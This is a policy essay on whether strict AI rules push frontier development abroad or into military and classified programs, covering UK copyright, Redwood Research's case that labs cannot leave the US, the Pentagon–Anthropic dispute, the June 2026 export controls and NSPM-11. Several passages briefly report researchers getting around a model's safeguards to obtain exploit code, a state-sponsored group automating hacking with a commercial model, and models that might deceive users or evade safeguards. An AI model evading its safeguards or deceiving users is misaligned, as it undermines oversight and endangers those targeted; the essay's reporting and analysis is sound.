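Copyright law comes close to banning AI training in Britain, although it was not designed to. A developer that copies protected works there to train a commercial model usually needs permission from every rights holder. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of possible reforms, concludes that existing law effectively prohibits training foundation models in the country. Officials know of no frontier training in British data centres, but they note that people and firms in Britain help develop frontier models. Staff can work on a model in London while it is trained in a country with looser copyright law.

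This resembles Belrose's prediction that people in restricted countries would train their models remotely on foreign hardware. It is hard to say how much of this is due to copyright. British companies made about 11 percent of the world's "notable" AI models in 2010–14, 3 percent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The UK government thinks copyright is probably a barrier, but that the decline may also reflect energy costs and a lack of computing power. The law was no stricter in 2025 than a decade earlier, but it restricts developers far more because they now want to copy much of the internet.

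Surveys of start-ups also suggest that regulation is a secondary reason to leave. Around one in three British AI start-ups is reportedly considering a move. Over 25 percent of these firms give better funding or a larger market as the main reason, and just over 10 percent mention regulation. Considering a move is much easier than making one, and the British AI sector more than doubled its economic output between 2023 and 2024. These figures don't isolate the effect of a rule on where people found or fund AI companies. Measuring that would require comparing similar countries before and after one of them changed its law.

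British copyright law applies to copying done in Britain, so a company can easily avoid it by training its model in the United States and then selling it to British customers. One of the government's options would close this gap by requiring imported models to have been developed in compliance with British copyright law. Officials warn that some overseas developers might then delay their releases or leave the British market. OpenAI objected that such a rule would infringe other countries' sovereignty.

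### Competition between regulators

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this kind of contest as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or enforce harder, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad. Companies can respond by leaving the market, as Google and Meta did in China when they would not accept its censorship laws. Companies are most likely to comply when they would lose more by evading, or when they fear that the next rule will be worse.

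Governments also compete with each other for AI companies and investment, and companies exploit the differences between them to shape or avoid rules. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025), the journal article on which the model is based, describes a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. Companies will exploit the gaps if countries tolerate different rules, but if each country insists on its own rules in full, companies have to build separate products or give up some markets, and everybody loses economies of scale.

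The outcome could be many national regimes that tolerate some evasion, international harmonisation, separate AI markets, or a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow one large market's strict rules everywhere because a single product is cheaper. Lancieri and colleagues expect partial fragmentation, with governments insisting on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and cooperating selectively in others. They thought the American deregulation of January 2025 might encourage companies to move operations to the United States.

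The model fits Europe's experience fairly well. Europe is a large market, and most companies have complied at least in part. But a government's power in this model comes mostly from its country's customers, so the model fits less well for a rule that stopped frontier development at home. A developer could not comply and continue its work there. It would have to stop, work in secret, find an exemption or move abroad. Such a rule would matter most in the United States, where the largest developers are.

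### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks strict rules would almost certainly not drive AI companies abroad if the president objected. Its paper *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* describes a company so unhappy with American politics or regulation that it wants to escape Washington's control. Renting machines from an American cloud provider would not achieve this, because the government could give orders to the provider. The company would have to move its chips, money, intellectual property and staff.

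Chips are the easiest thing for the government to stop from leaving the country. Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the president can tighten without asking Congress. Shipping a controlled chip abroad counts as an export even if the owner doesn't sell it, so a company could need a licence to move its own chips.

Redwood Research argues that the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop an AI company from moving money and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) overseas. The law lets the president block transactions and freeze assets in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any relocation would involve some foreign transaction, such as leasing a building, so the law could apply even if no chips moved. Violations are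 crimes. Courts recently ruled against President Trump's tariffs, which rested on the same law, but Redwood Research thinks that ruling matters little here because tariffs are taxes and blocking a relocation would be a prohibition.

This legal case is weakest on the weights. The emergency law does not let the president restrict "information or informational materials", and judges relied on that exception in 2020 to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A company would surely argue that weights are information. But the exception does not protect some material already under export controls, so the government could put export controls on the weights first. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, which suggests the government would be willing to try.

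A company could not leave in secret either. Smugglers typically move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would have to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would know about the plan, and any banks, shipping firms and cloud providers that helped would be breaking the law too.

The remaining option is to abandon everything and start again abroad. Redwood Research accepts that the government probably couldn't stop individuals from emigrating with their own savings. But they would arrive without the model weights, and they probably wouldn't remember enough to catch up with their former rivals. They would also struggle to buy new chips, because the US government can threaten to cut manufacturers off from American equipment and software. Any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to refuse the emigrants as customers.

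Redwood Research ends its essay by comparing a frontier developer's departure from the United States to Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, announcing a move to Canada. It expects the White House, Congress and most of the public to support blocking such a departure, even to an allied country. It concludes that companies cannot credibly threaten to move abroad if they are regulated.

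### Chip sales, Gulf data centres and slow departures

The US government has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China, the country's main rival, so one might doubt that it would stop an American company from moving to Canada. Redwood Research responds that chip sales earn profits and tax revenue at home, and that officials can defend them as a way to keep other countries dependent on American suppliers. A departing developer would take its profits with it. The government can also stop chip sales later, but it could hardly make a company come back.

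These are good reasons to expect a president to act, but the powers are discretionary. If Congress overrode a veto to impose a moratorium, the president might be reluctant to use emergency powers to keep companies under a law he had tried to stop. The powers would therefore be a stronger barrier to companies leaving because of the president's own policies than to companies leaving because of a law he opposed.

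Data centres abroad are a better route, particularly in the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and others are keen to build them. A Biden administration rule required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but it is no longer in force. Redwood Research still expects Washington to make sure that developers need American data centres to stay at the frontier. Washington can also refuse to license replacement chips for foreign data centres, though this would take time to have an effect. A Gulf state that already had enough chips could host a forbidden training run for as long as the chips lasted, so export controls are better at limiting how long such an arrangement could continue than at preventing a single run.

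A gradual departure would be harder to block than a sudden one because no single step would look like leaving. Companies already open foreign offices for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI has committed 300 million Singapore dollars (about $234 million) to Singapore's AI industry and opened an applied AI lab there, according to The Executive Brief's *Singapore courts OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic*. Researchers often change employers and countries, and people from Google DeepMind and Meta started the French developer Mistral. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so over a decade, where new data centres are built matters more than where existing ones are. Redwood Research thinks that even a slow departure would provoke a backlash and that separating a company from American banks and cloud providers would remain very difficult. That is plausible for a whole company but less convincing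 for a particular line of research, which a few dozen people could take to a foreign employer.

A California company could avoid most of these obstacles by renting machines abroad, since nobody would have to emigrate and no chips would have to cross a border. It would still be subject to American law, because its executives and bank accounts are in the United States, and anyone who directs a training run from San Francisco is acting there wherever the machines are. Remote training gets around rules that depend on where the computing happens, like British copyright law. A rule that covered American companies and residents wherever they trained their models would be much harder to escape this way, although regulators would still have to find out about the run.

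Few other governments have this kind of hold over their companies. America's comes largely from its position in the chip supply chain and international banking. A British or French company that wanted to leave would face fewer obstacles, and leaving might bring several of them closer to investors. Strict rules are therefore more likely to push companies out of middle-sized countries than out of the United States. If Redwood Research is right, an American ban would mostly leave companies to either stop or seek an exemption at home, most obviously for military work.

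### Manus and the limits of an offshore address

China has shown that a home government can still intervene in a company's business after it moves abroad. Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents, relocated its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. According to The Executive Brief, the company moved to avoid Western regulatory scrutiny and raise money abroad more easily. That December, it agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the companies to unwind the deal.

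Manus was legally a Singapore company, but its operations in China gave Beijing jurisdiction. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer who works on China, said regulators "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure to the technology's Chinese origin". He expects any AI start-up founded in China to face the same scrutiny if it tries to sell to an American buyer.

The case partly supports Redwood Research's view that governments will not let valuable AI companies go easily. Beijing acted when an American company tried to buy Manus, months after Manus had moved. Manus was also trying to escape foreign suspicion of Chinese companies, and nobody has suggested that it left to avoid strict Chinese safety rules. Beijing might not have intervened if a company had moved abroad, kept no staff in China and never sought a foreign buyer. But a frontier developer needs large amounts of outside capital,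 so it would be hard to build one that way.

### Austria's offer to Anthropic

The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 led to an attempt to draw the company to Europe, the opposite of the direction critics of regulation usually predict. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission proposing that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" in Europe. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he offered legal certainty, market access and capital. He did not explain how the plan would work and admitted that people would doubt it was possible, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Anthropic did not immediately comment.

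Belrose predicted in 2023 that governments outside a pause would court AI companies from countries inside one. Pröll's letter partly fits that prediction, since it came only a few weeks after an American restriction. But Austria belongs to the EU, whose civilian AI rules are stricter than America's, and Pröll's selling point was that those rules are predictable. A company may prefer strict rules it can plan around to looser ones that let officials suddenly cut off its customers.

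The Recursive, a publication that covers European technology, calls this a reversal for the AI Act, which critics had long cited as a reason for AI companies to avoid Europe. But it doubts that Europe could offer much independence. The United States controls roughly three-quarters of the world's frontier AI computing, and American companies supply about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. If Anthropic moved its headquarters to Vienna, it would still need American chips and probably American data centres, so Washington could still restrict it.

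## Is frontier AI already moving into military and classified programs, and why?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies already use frontier models on classified networks, and the American government now tests new models against secret criteria. Most development remains civilian. The leading companies still train their models in commercial data centres for commercial customers, then supply copies or adapted versions to the military. The Pentagon plans to train some of those copies on classified data, but there is no public evidence that any government is training a frontier model of its own. A strict civilian law cannot have caused the American shifts of 2026, because Congress had not passed one.

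### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the armed forces could use its models. According to Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the company was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national-security customers. Its contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

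In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. He also wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to force the company to remove its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

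President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove its products. Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a California judge struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might alter its model, Claude, to prevent work the Pentagon thought the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

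Meanwhile the Pentagon had found other suppliers. On May 1 it signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

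This looks a little like displacement. One supplier restricted its product, and within months the customer had moved its business to suppliers it expected to be less restrictive. But the work was classified before the dispute began, so changing supplier did not make it more secret. Unlike a law, Anthropic's refusal also did not bind its rivals. And Amodei thought the two forbidden uses had never delayed the military's adoption of Claude, so Anthropic had probably been willing to do most of the work that moved.

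Military customers may also want a different model from the one the public gets. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and received a version of OpenAI's contract that asked for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was a draft, that it had rejected the clause, and that the final contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). It is still unclear whether the signed contract includes the clause. A low-refusal model would not need a secret training program, because companies already make helpful-only versions of their models for their own staff.

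### The June orders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* identifies Mythos as the trigger for the order, and a legal analysis on Mondaq also names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

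The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The order is separate from NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI in national security issued the same month.

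The secrecy of the test is new. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the test with the European Union's approach. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models and evaluate them, but a published law sets out its powers. RUSI objects that outsiders cannot see the test's criteria, but it does not think government access is illegitimate.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much blunter tool, an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on June 9. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality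 in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also trained an extra classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

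In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic commits to giving officials earlier access to some models and their safeguards, setting up teams to work on shared government priorities, and providing a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

The June 12 directive is the closest the United States has come to a strict federal restriction on a frontier model. Anthropic complied, negotiated, and ended up working more closely with the government. It did not move any development abroad or hide it. This is slight evidence against Belrose's forecast of flight and for a pull towards the state. But the restriction lasted less than three weeks and applied to access, not training, so it is a poor guide to what a company would do under a long ban.

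### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI was ready to release its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, two weeks after the directive. At the government's request, it began on June 26 with a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it gave to officials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration would approve customers case by case so that intelligence agencies could look for threats before hostile governments got access. OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, the administration allowed a broad launch.

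In early August, officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. The companies agreed to it, and the administration decided not to publish it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, it reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, they keep it in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limit their own employees' use of it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, objected that the rules cannot protect the public if only the companies know them.

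The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name. It argues that although no single step amounts to a licence, a company that has watched the government pull Anthropic's models will treat the next request as an order. OpenAI's behaviour fits that reading. But no company has publicly refused a review and then suffered for it, so nobody knows how voluntary the arrangement is.

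The government now decides through secret channels who may use a new model and when. A company can still train what it likes, and it can use a model in house without entering the review, since the 30 days are counted back from a planned release.

### Training on classified data

The closest thing to classified development is a plan that MIT Technology Review disclosed in 2026. Frontier models already read classified documents to answer questions, but they do not learn from them. The Pentagon is discussing secure environments where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data, according to OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that the Pentagon would train copies of the models in a data centre accredited for secret work. The Decoder adds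 that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need security clearances to see it, and tests on unclassified data would come first.

This is further training of a finished model, so the expensive first stage would still happen in ordinary data centres. A model that had learned from battlefield reports might have knowledge and abilities that its public version lacks, and no outside researcher could test it. But the commercial model would limit how capable it could be. If a moratorium stopped the company from making new models, the Pentagon could go on adapting old ones for years, but it could not get a better starting point this way.

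Companies are also building computing capacity for classified work. The AI cloud provider CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos will run an AI cloud inside secure facilities for intelligence and defence agencies, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon has launched a cloud service for contractors' classified work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026). In November 2025, Amazon also announced a plan to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government, with nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its secret and unclassified government regions.

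Amazon's planned capacity matters most for displacement because a gigawatt is the scale of the largest commercial AI sites. If it is built in full, it could give the government enough computing for a very large training run. But the capacity would be spread over several regions and security levels, and Amazon has promoted it for running models and analysing data, not for training a rival to its customers' models.

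For now, government users are behind the public in access to AI tools. One official told Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude on a home computer could do what takes four hours on government systems, where staff can't build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, and it has the most ambitious federal AI program on paper. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, calling it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the department to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models in one platform, train specialised scientific models on it, and use AI agents to run research. The mission's stated purposes include national security, energy and scientific discovery.

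Genesis is organised differently from the Manhattan Project, to which it has been compared. In the 1940s the government directed the whole effort and kept its existence secret. Genesis is public, and in December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It depends on the companies that a state program would replace if strict civilian rules displaced frontier development. Its models are mainly meant for problems such as fusion, materials and biotechnology, and are not general-purpose frontier models.

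Its hardware is large by the standards of government science. Nvidia and Oracle are building Solstice, a machine with 100,000 advanced AI chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. But a leading developer uses millions of chips, which is why Redwood Research thought such a company could never move abroad secretly.

### Could a state program match the leading labs?

No publicly known government program has anything close to the money that frontier development requires. The Pentagon's 2025 prototype contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, in OpenAI's case over two years. Sam Altman said GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, cost more than $100 million, so one of those contracts would have paid for perhaps two models like it. The Energy Department announced about $320 million for Genesis in December 2025. The founder of Ask Sage,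 an AI platform that many Pentagon teams use, told Fortune that the market for secure government AI infrastructure was "probably" worth $2 billion.

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, mostly for drones and other vehicles. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made roughly $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, largely in data centres. That is about thirty times the Pentagon's request, not counting what AI developers spent on researchers and renting computers.

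Governments could spend more than these sums. The American defence budget is around $1 trillion a year, and Congress could fund a leading laboratory with a fraction of it. Chips and people would be harder to get than money. Companies have already ordered most of the advanced chips, and they pay researchers salaries that the civil service cannot match. Building a competitive laboratory from nothing would probably take years. Hiring an existing company or taking control of one would be quicker, which helps to explain the recurring talk of seizing laboratories.

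Governments currently seem unlikely to replace private developers entirely with their own programs. If a strict law came into force soon, a government that wanted to continue frontier development would almost certainly do so through the companies it had just restricted.

### What is known about China

The evidence on China's military programs is thin, and most of it concerns purchasing. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI contracts from public notices and estimated that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. Much of the money went to uses such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and predicting when machines would need repair. The estimate predates ChatGPT, and the public notices leave out secret contracts.

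More recent clues suggest that China's military relies on models built by private companies. In 2024, researchers at institutions linked to the armed forces described ChatBIT, a tool for military questions that they had built by adapting Llama, whose weights Meta publishes. In June 2025, an anonymous American official told reporters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was supporting military and intelligence work. RUSI notes that, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

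China could still have a secret frontier project that the people who built ChatBIT didn't know about. But American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and a large hidden training run would have to take chips from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose published models are still close to the American frontier. This is some reason to doubt that a big program exists, but not a strong one, because outsiders know little about how many chips China has.

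China's government may also have little reason to move development into the military. Its "military-civil fusion" policy is meant to make commercial technology available to the armed forces, and a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. In January 2025 the state set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) fund to invest in AI businesses. If officials can already use what companies make, the military could benefit from that work without a civilian safety rule pushing it elsewhere.

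### Did safety rules cause any of this?

Procurement explains the Pentagon's part in moving frontier AI into classified programs. Weeks before the break with Anthropic, officials were already pressing the leading companies to put their tools on classified networks with fewer restrictions on users, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. Michael later said the Pentagon also wanted several suppliers because relying on one model would leave the armed forces exposed if its maker fell behind. The only safety rules involved were Anthropic's own contract terms. Classified training has a similar motive, since a model trained on data from real operations might answer military questions better.

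Concern about AI's cyber abilities explains most of what happened in June. The only test in the order is for cyber abilities, the June 12 directive followed a report about finding software flaws, and GPT-5.6 was delayed because officials worried about the same kind of threat. Genesis has more to do with rivalry, and its founding order describes a race for global technological dominance.

The disclosure rules in California and the EU were already in force, but neither the companies nor the administration appears to have cited them as a reason for any of the shifts. Avoiding having to send California a risk summary also seems an unlikely reason for a company to seek classified work.

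The lack of a civilian law may instead have contributed to the secrecy. When Mythos appeared, the federal government had no civilian statute for reviewing or delaying a release, so it used a secret benchmark and export controls. Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers have criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill to put a civilian-led federal framework in charge, told Fortune that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

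I would not push this too far.

 

A security agency might have wanted a classified test even if Congress had passed a law for a civilian one. The EU published its law without first having to deal with a model like Mythos.

Military use, secret testing and classified computing all grew in 2026 while Congress left frontier development unrestricted. This growth mainly provides a baseline for judging whether strict civilian rules push development into military or classified programs, since anyone measuring the effect of a later law would have to subtract the growth already under way. For example, if classified projects would have risen from 2 percent of frontier development to 10 percent without a law, but rose to 25 percent with one, the law would be responsible for 15 points of the 23-point increase.

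A strict law could still have an effect. If it exempted defence work, a contract that is now a small part of a company's revenue could become its only legal way to continue frontier development. Companies are better placed to make that move than they were in 2023, when Belrose did not list defence programs as an escape route. Seven companies have agreements for classified networks, some of their engineers have clearances, and cloud providers are building secure data centres. Nobody did this to escape regulation, but it would make escaping easier and faster.

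## Would a military or state program have less oversight than a regulated company?

The public would see much less of a classified frontier program than it sees of a company under California's SB 53. A few officials might see more, and they could stop the work, which California cannot do. But SB 53 covers the dangers of building and running a powerful model, while most American checks on military AI cover weapons and decisions to use force. A general-purpose model that moved into a defence program could therefore escape much of California's law without coming under many of the Pentagon's rules.

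### Who can see the work and who can stop it

SB 53 is a disclosure law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company that earns more than $500 million a year. The state cannot halt a training run, and it keeps individual incident reports confidential, although from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries.

| | Large company under SB 53 | Classified US defence program |
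|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Usually nothing about the model |
| Which outside officials see more | The Office of Emergency Services, which receives summaries of in-house risks | Congressional committees and the inspector general |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None specific to frontier models |
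| Who tests the work | The company, with outside evaluators if it wants them | Pentagon reviewers and testers, mainly for weapons |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Covers employees who assess or manage the most serious risks | Covers service members, civil servants, intelligence staff and contractors, through cleared channels |
| Who can stop the work | The company's own leaders | The chain of command up to the president, or Congress |

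Congress has the strongest formal powers, since it can demand briefings, cut off money or ban a program. For the most sensitive programs, though, the defence secretary can limit briefings to the chair and senior minority member of each of the four defence panels, eight people in all. They can't ask an outside AI researcher for advice unless the researcher has the right clearance.

The Pentagon also doesn't always wait for Congress. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts, though the command requires legislation. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the officials in charge wrote in November that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

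The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate a program and demand documents. But the defense secretary can block an investigation to protect national security, provided Congress is notified, and the president can dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

Military whistleblowers have legal protection. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, lists four existing sets of protections, for service members, civil servants, intelligence staff and defence contractors' employees. They can take concerns to inspectors general and, in many cases, to Congress. SB 53 similarly protects reports to the authorities but not leaks to the press. The main difference is that, if the authorities do nothing, an engineer at a private company can resign and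 criticise it publicly, at some legal risk, while an engineer who disclosed classified information could go to prison.

### The checks Congress has already passed

Congress makes most of its rules for military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on defence policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, examines the fiscal year 2026 act. That act ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The method is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems.

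A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that these exclusions arguably cover the frontier of the Pentagon's development, where the stakes may be highest. A secret model that a hundred researchers were training and testing would fall outside the definition, and critics of strict civilian rules worry about exactly this kind of program.

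The same law requires an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to write a policy on evaluating and controlling advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking). No other part of the law comes as close to addressing the risks of frontier development. But the committee has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. It was due to start work by April 1, 2026, and at the end of June there was still no public sign of it. The Pentagon didn't have to announce the committee, so it may already have been meeting. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027.

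The Pentagon's best-known internal safeguard is Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need, but must give Congress an unclassified explanation within 30 days. The Pentagon also sends Congress an annual report on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved.

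The public learns little from any of this. A Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons from the design stage onward, but a general-purpose model that writes code or reads intelligence reports is not a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that runs the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. Even with that change, the directive would not cover a laboratory training a model with no particular weapon in mind.

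### What NSPM-11 changed

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, sets AI policy for the military and intelligence agencies. It replaced NSM-25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI. If a commercial product is unsuitable because of "security or mission limitations", they may customise one or develop their own.

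An agency could argue that a moratorium on civilian models had created such a limitation. NSPM-11 also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", if Congress provides the money. Neither provision launches a government frontier program, but a president would not need to change the policy to start one.

NSPM-11 weakens one check that companies now provide, which is their ability to switch off their own models. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no vendor can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The rule is meant to stop a supplier from switching off a tool in the middle of a battle, but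 it would also restrict a developer that discovered after delivery that its model was deceiving users or evading its safeguards. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody in June, whereas a military supplier would have to persuade the government to act.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks NSPM-11 treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He notes that it also moves testing in-house, whereas under Biden the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology ran voluntary tests of frontier models. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the safeguards. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, both want Congress to act. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum,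 Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memo's promises on civil liberties as "lip service".

NSPM-11 set deadlines for eleven pieces of work. Four were due within 90 days, by September 3: a new version of Directive 3000.09, a governance policy for AI in national-security systems, a classified annex and the computing plan. The other seven, due by October 3, include standard testing methods, a joint strategy for managing AI risk and faster procurement.

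The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new Directive 3000.09 by early December. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether some of the other work has met its deadlines, because the annex is secret and the testing methods will become public only "where appropriate".

### Why military custody could be more dangerous

Secrecy excludes people who often find problems. Amazon researchers, not government testers, wrote the report on Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June export controls. They could not have tested a classified model without the government's permission. Journalists and academics would also be excluded, and so would most foreign researchers, because American security clearances are normally open only to citizens.

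Courts would also have less power. A judge can order a company to hand over internal documents, but the government can withhold evidence by claiming it contains state secrets. The Supreme Court endorsed this privilege in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash, after the air force refused to release its accident report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained no obvious secrets.

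Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, criticised the secrecy of the administration's new testing arrangements on a podcast in June. Hidden Forces, another podcast, describes him as OpenAI's incoming head of strategic futures. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026), Ball thinks about 15 people are improvising AI policy without civilian standards bodies or enough technical expertise, and warned that a government monopoly could lead to "very scary outcomes". OpenAI would lose a great deal from such a monopoly, so Ball has an interest in opposing it. But he has also worked in the White House, and the lack of civilian expertise would be a problem whatever his motives.

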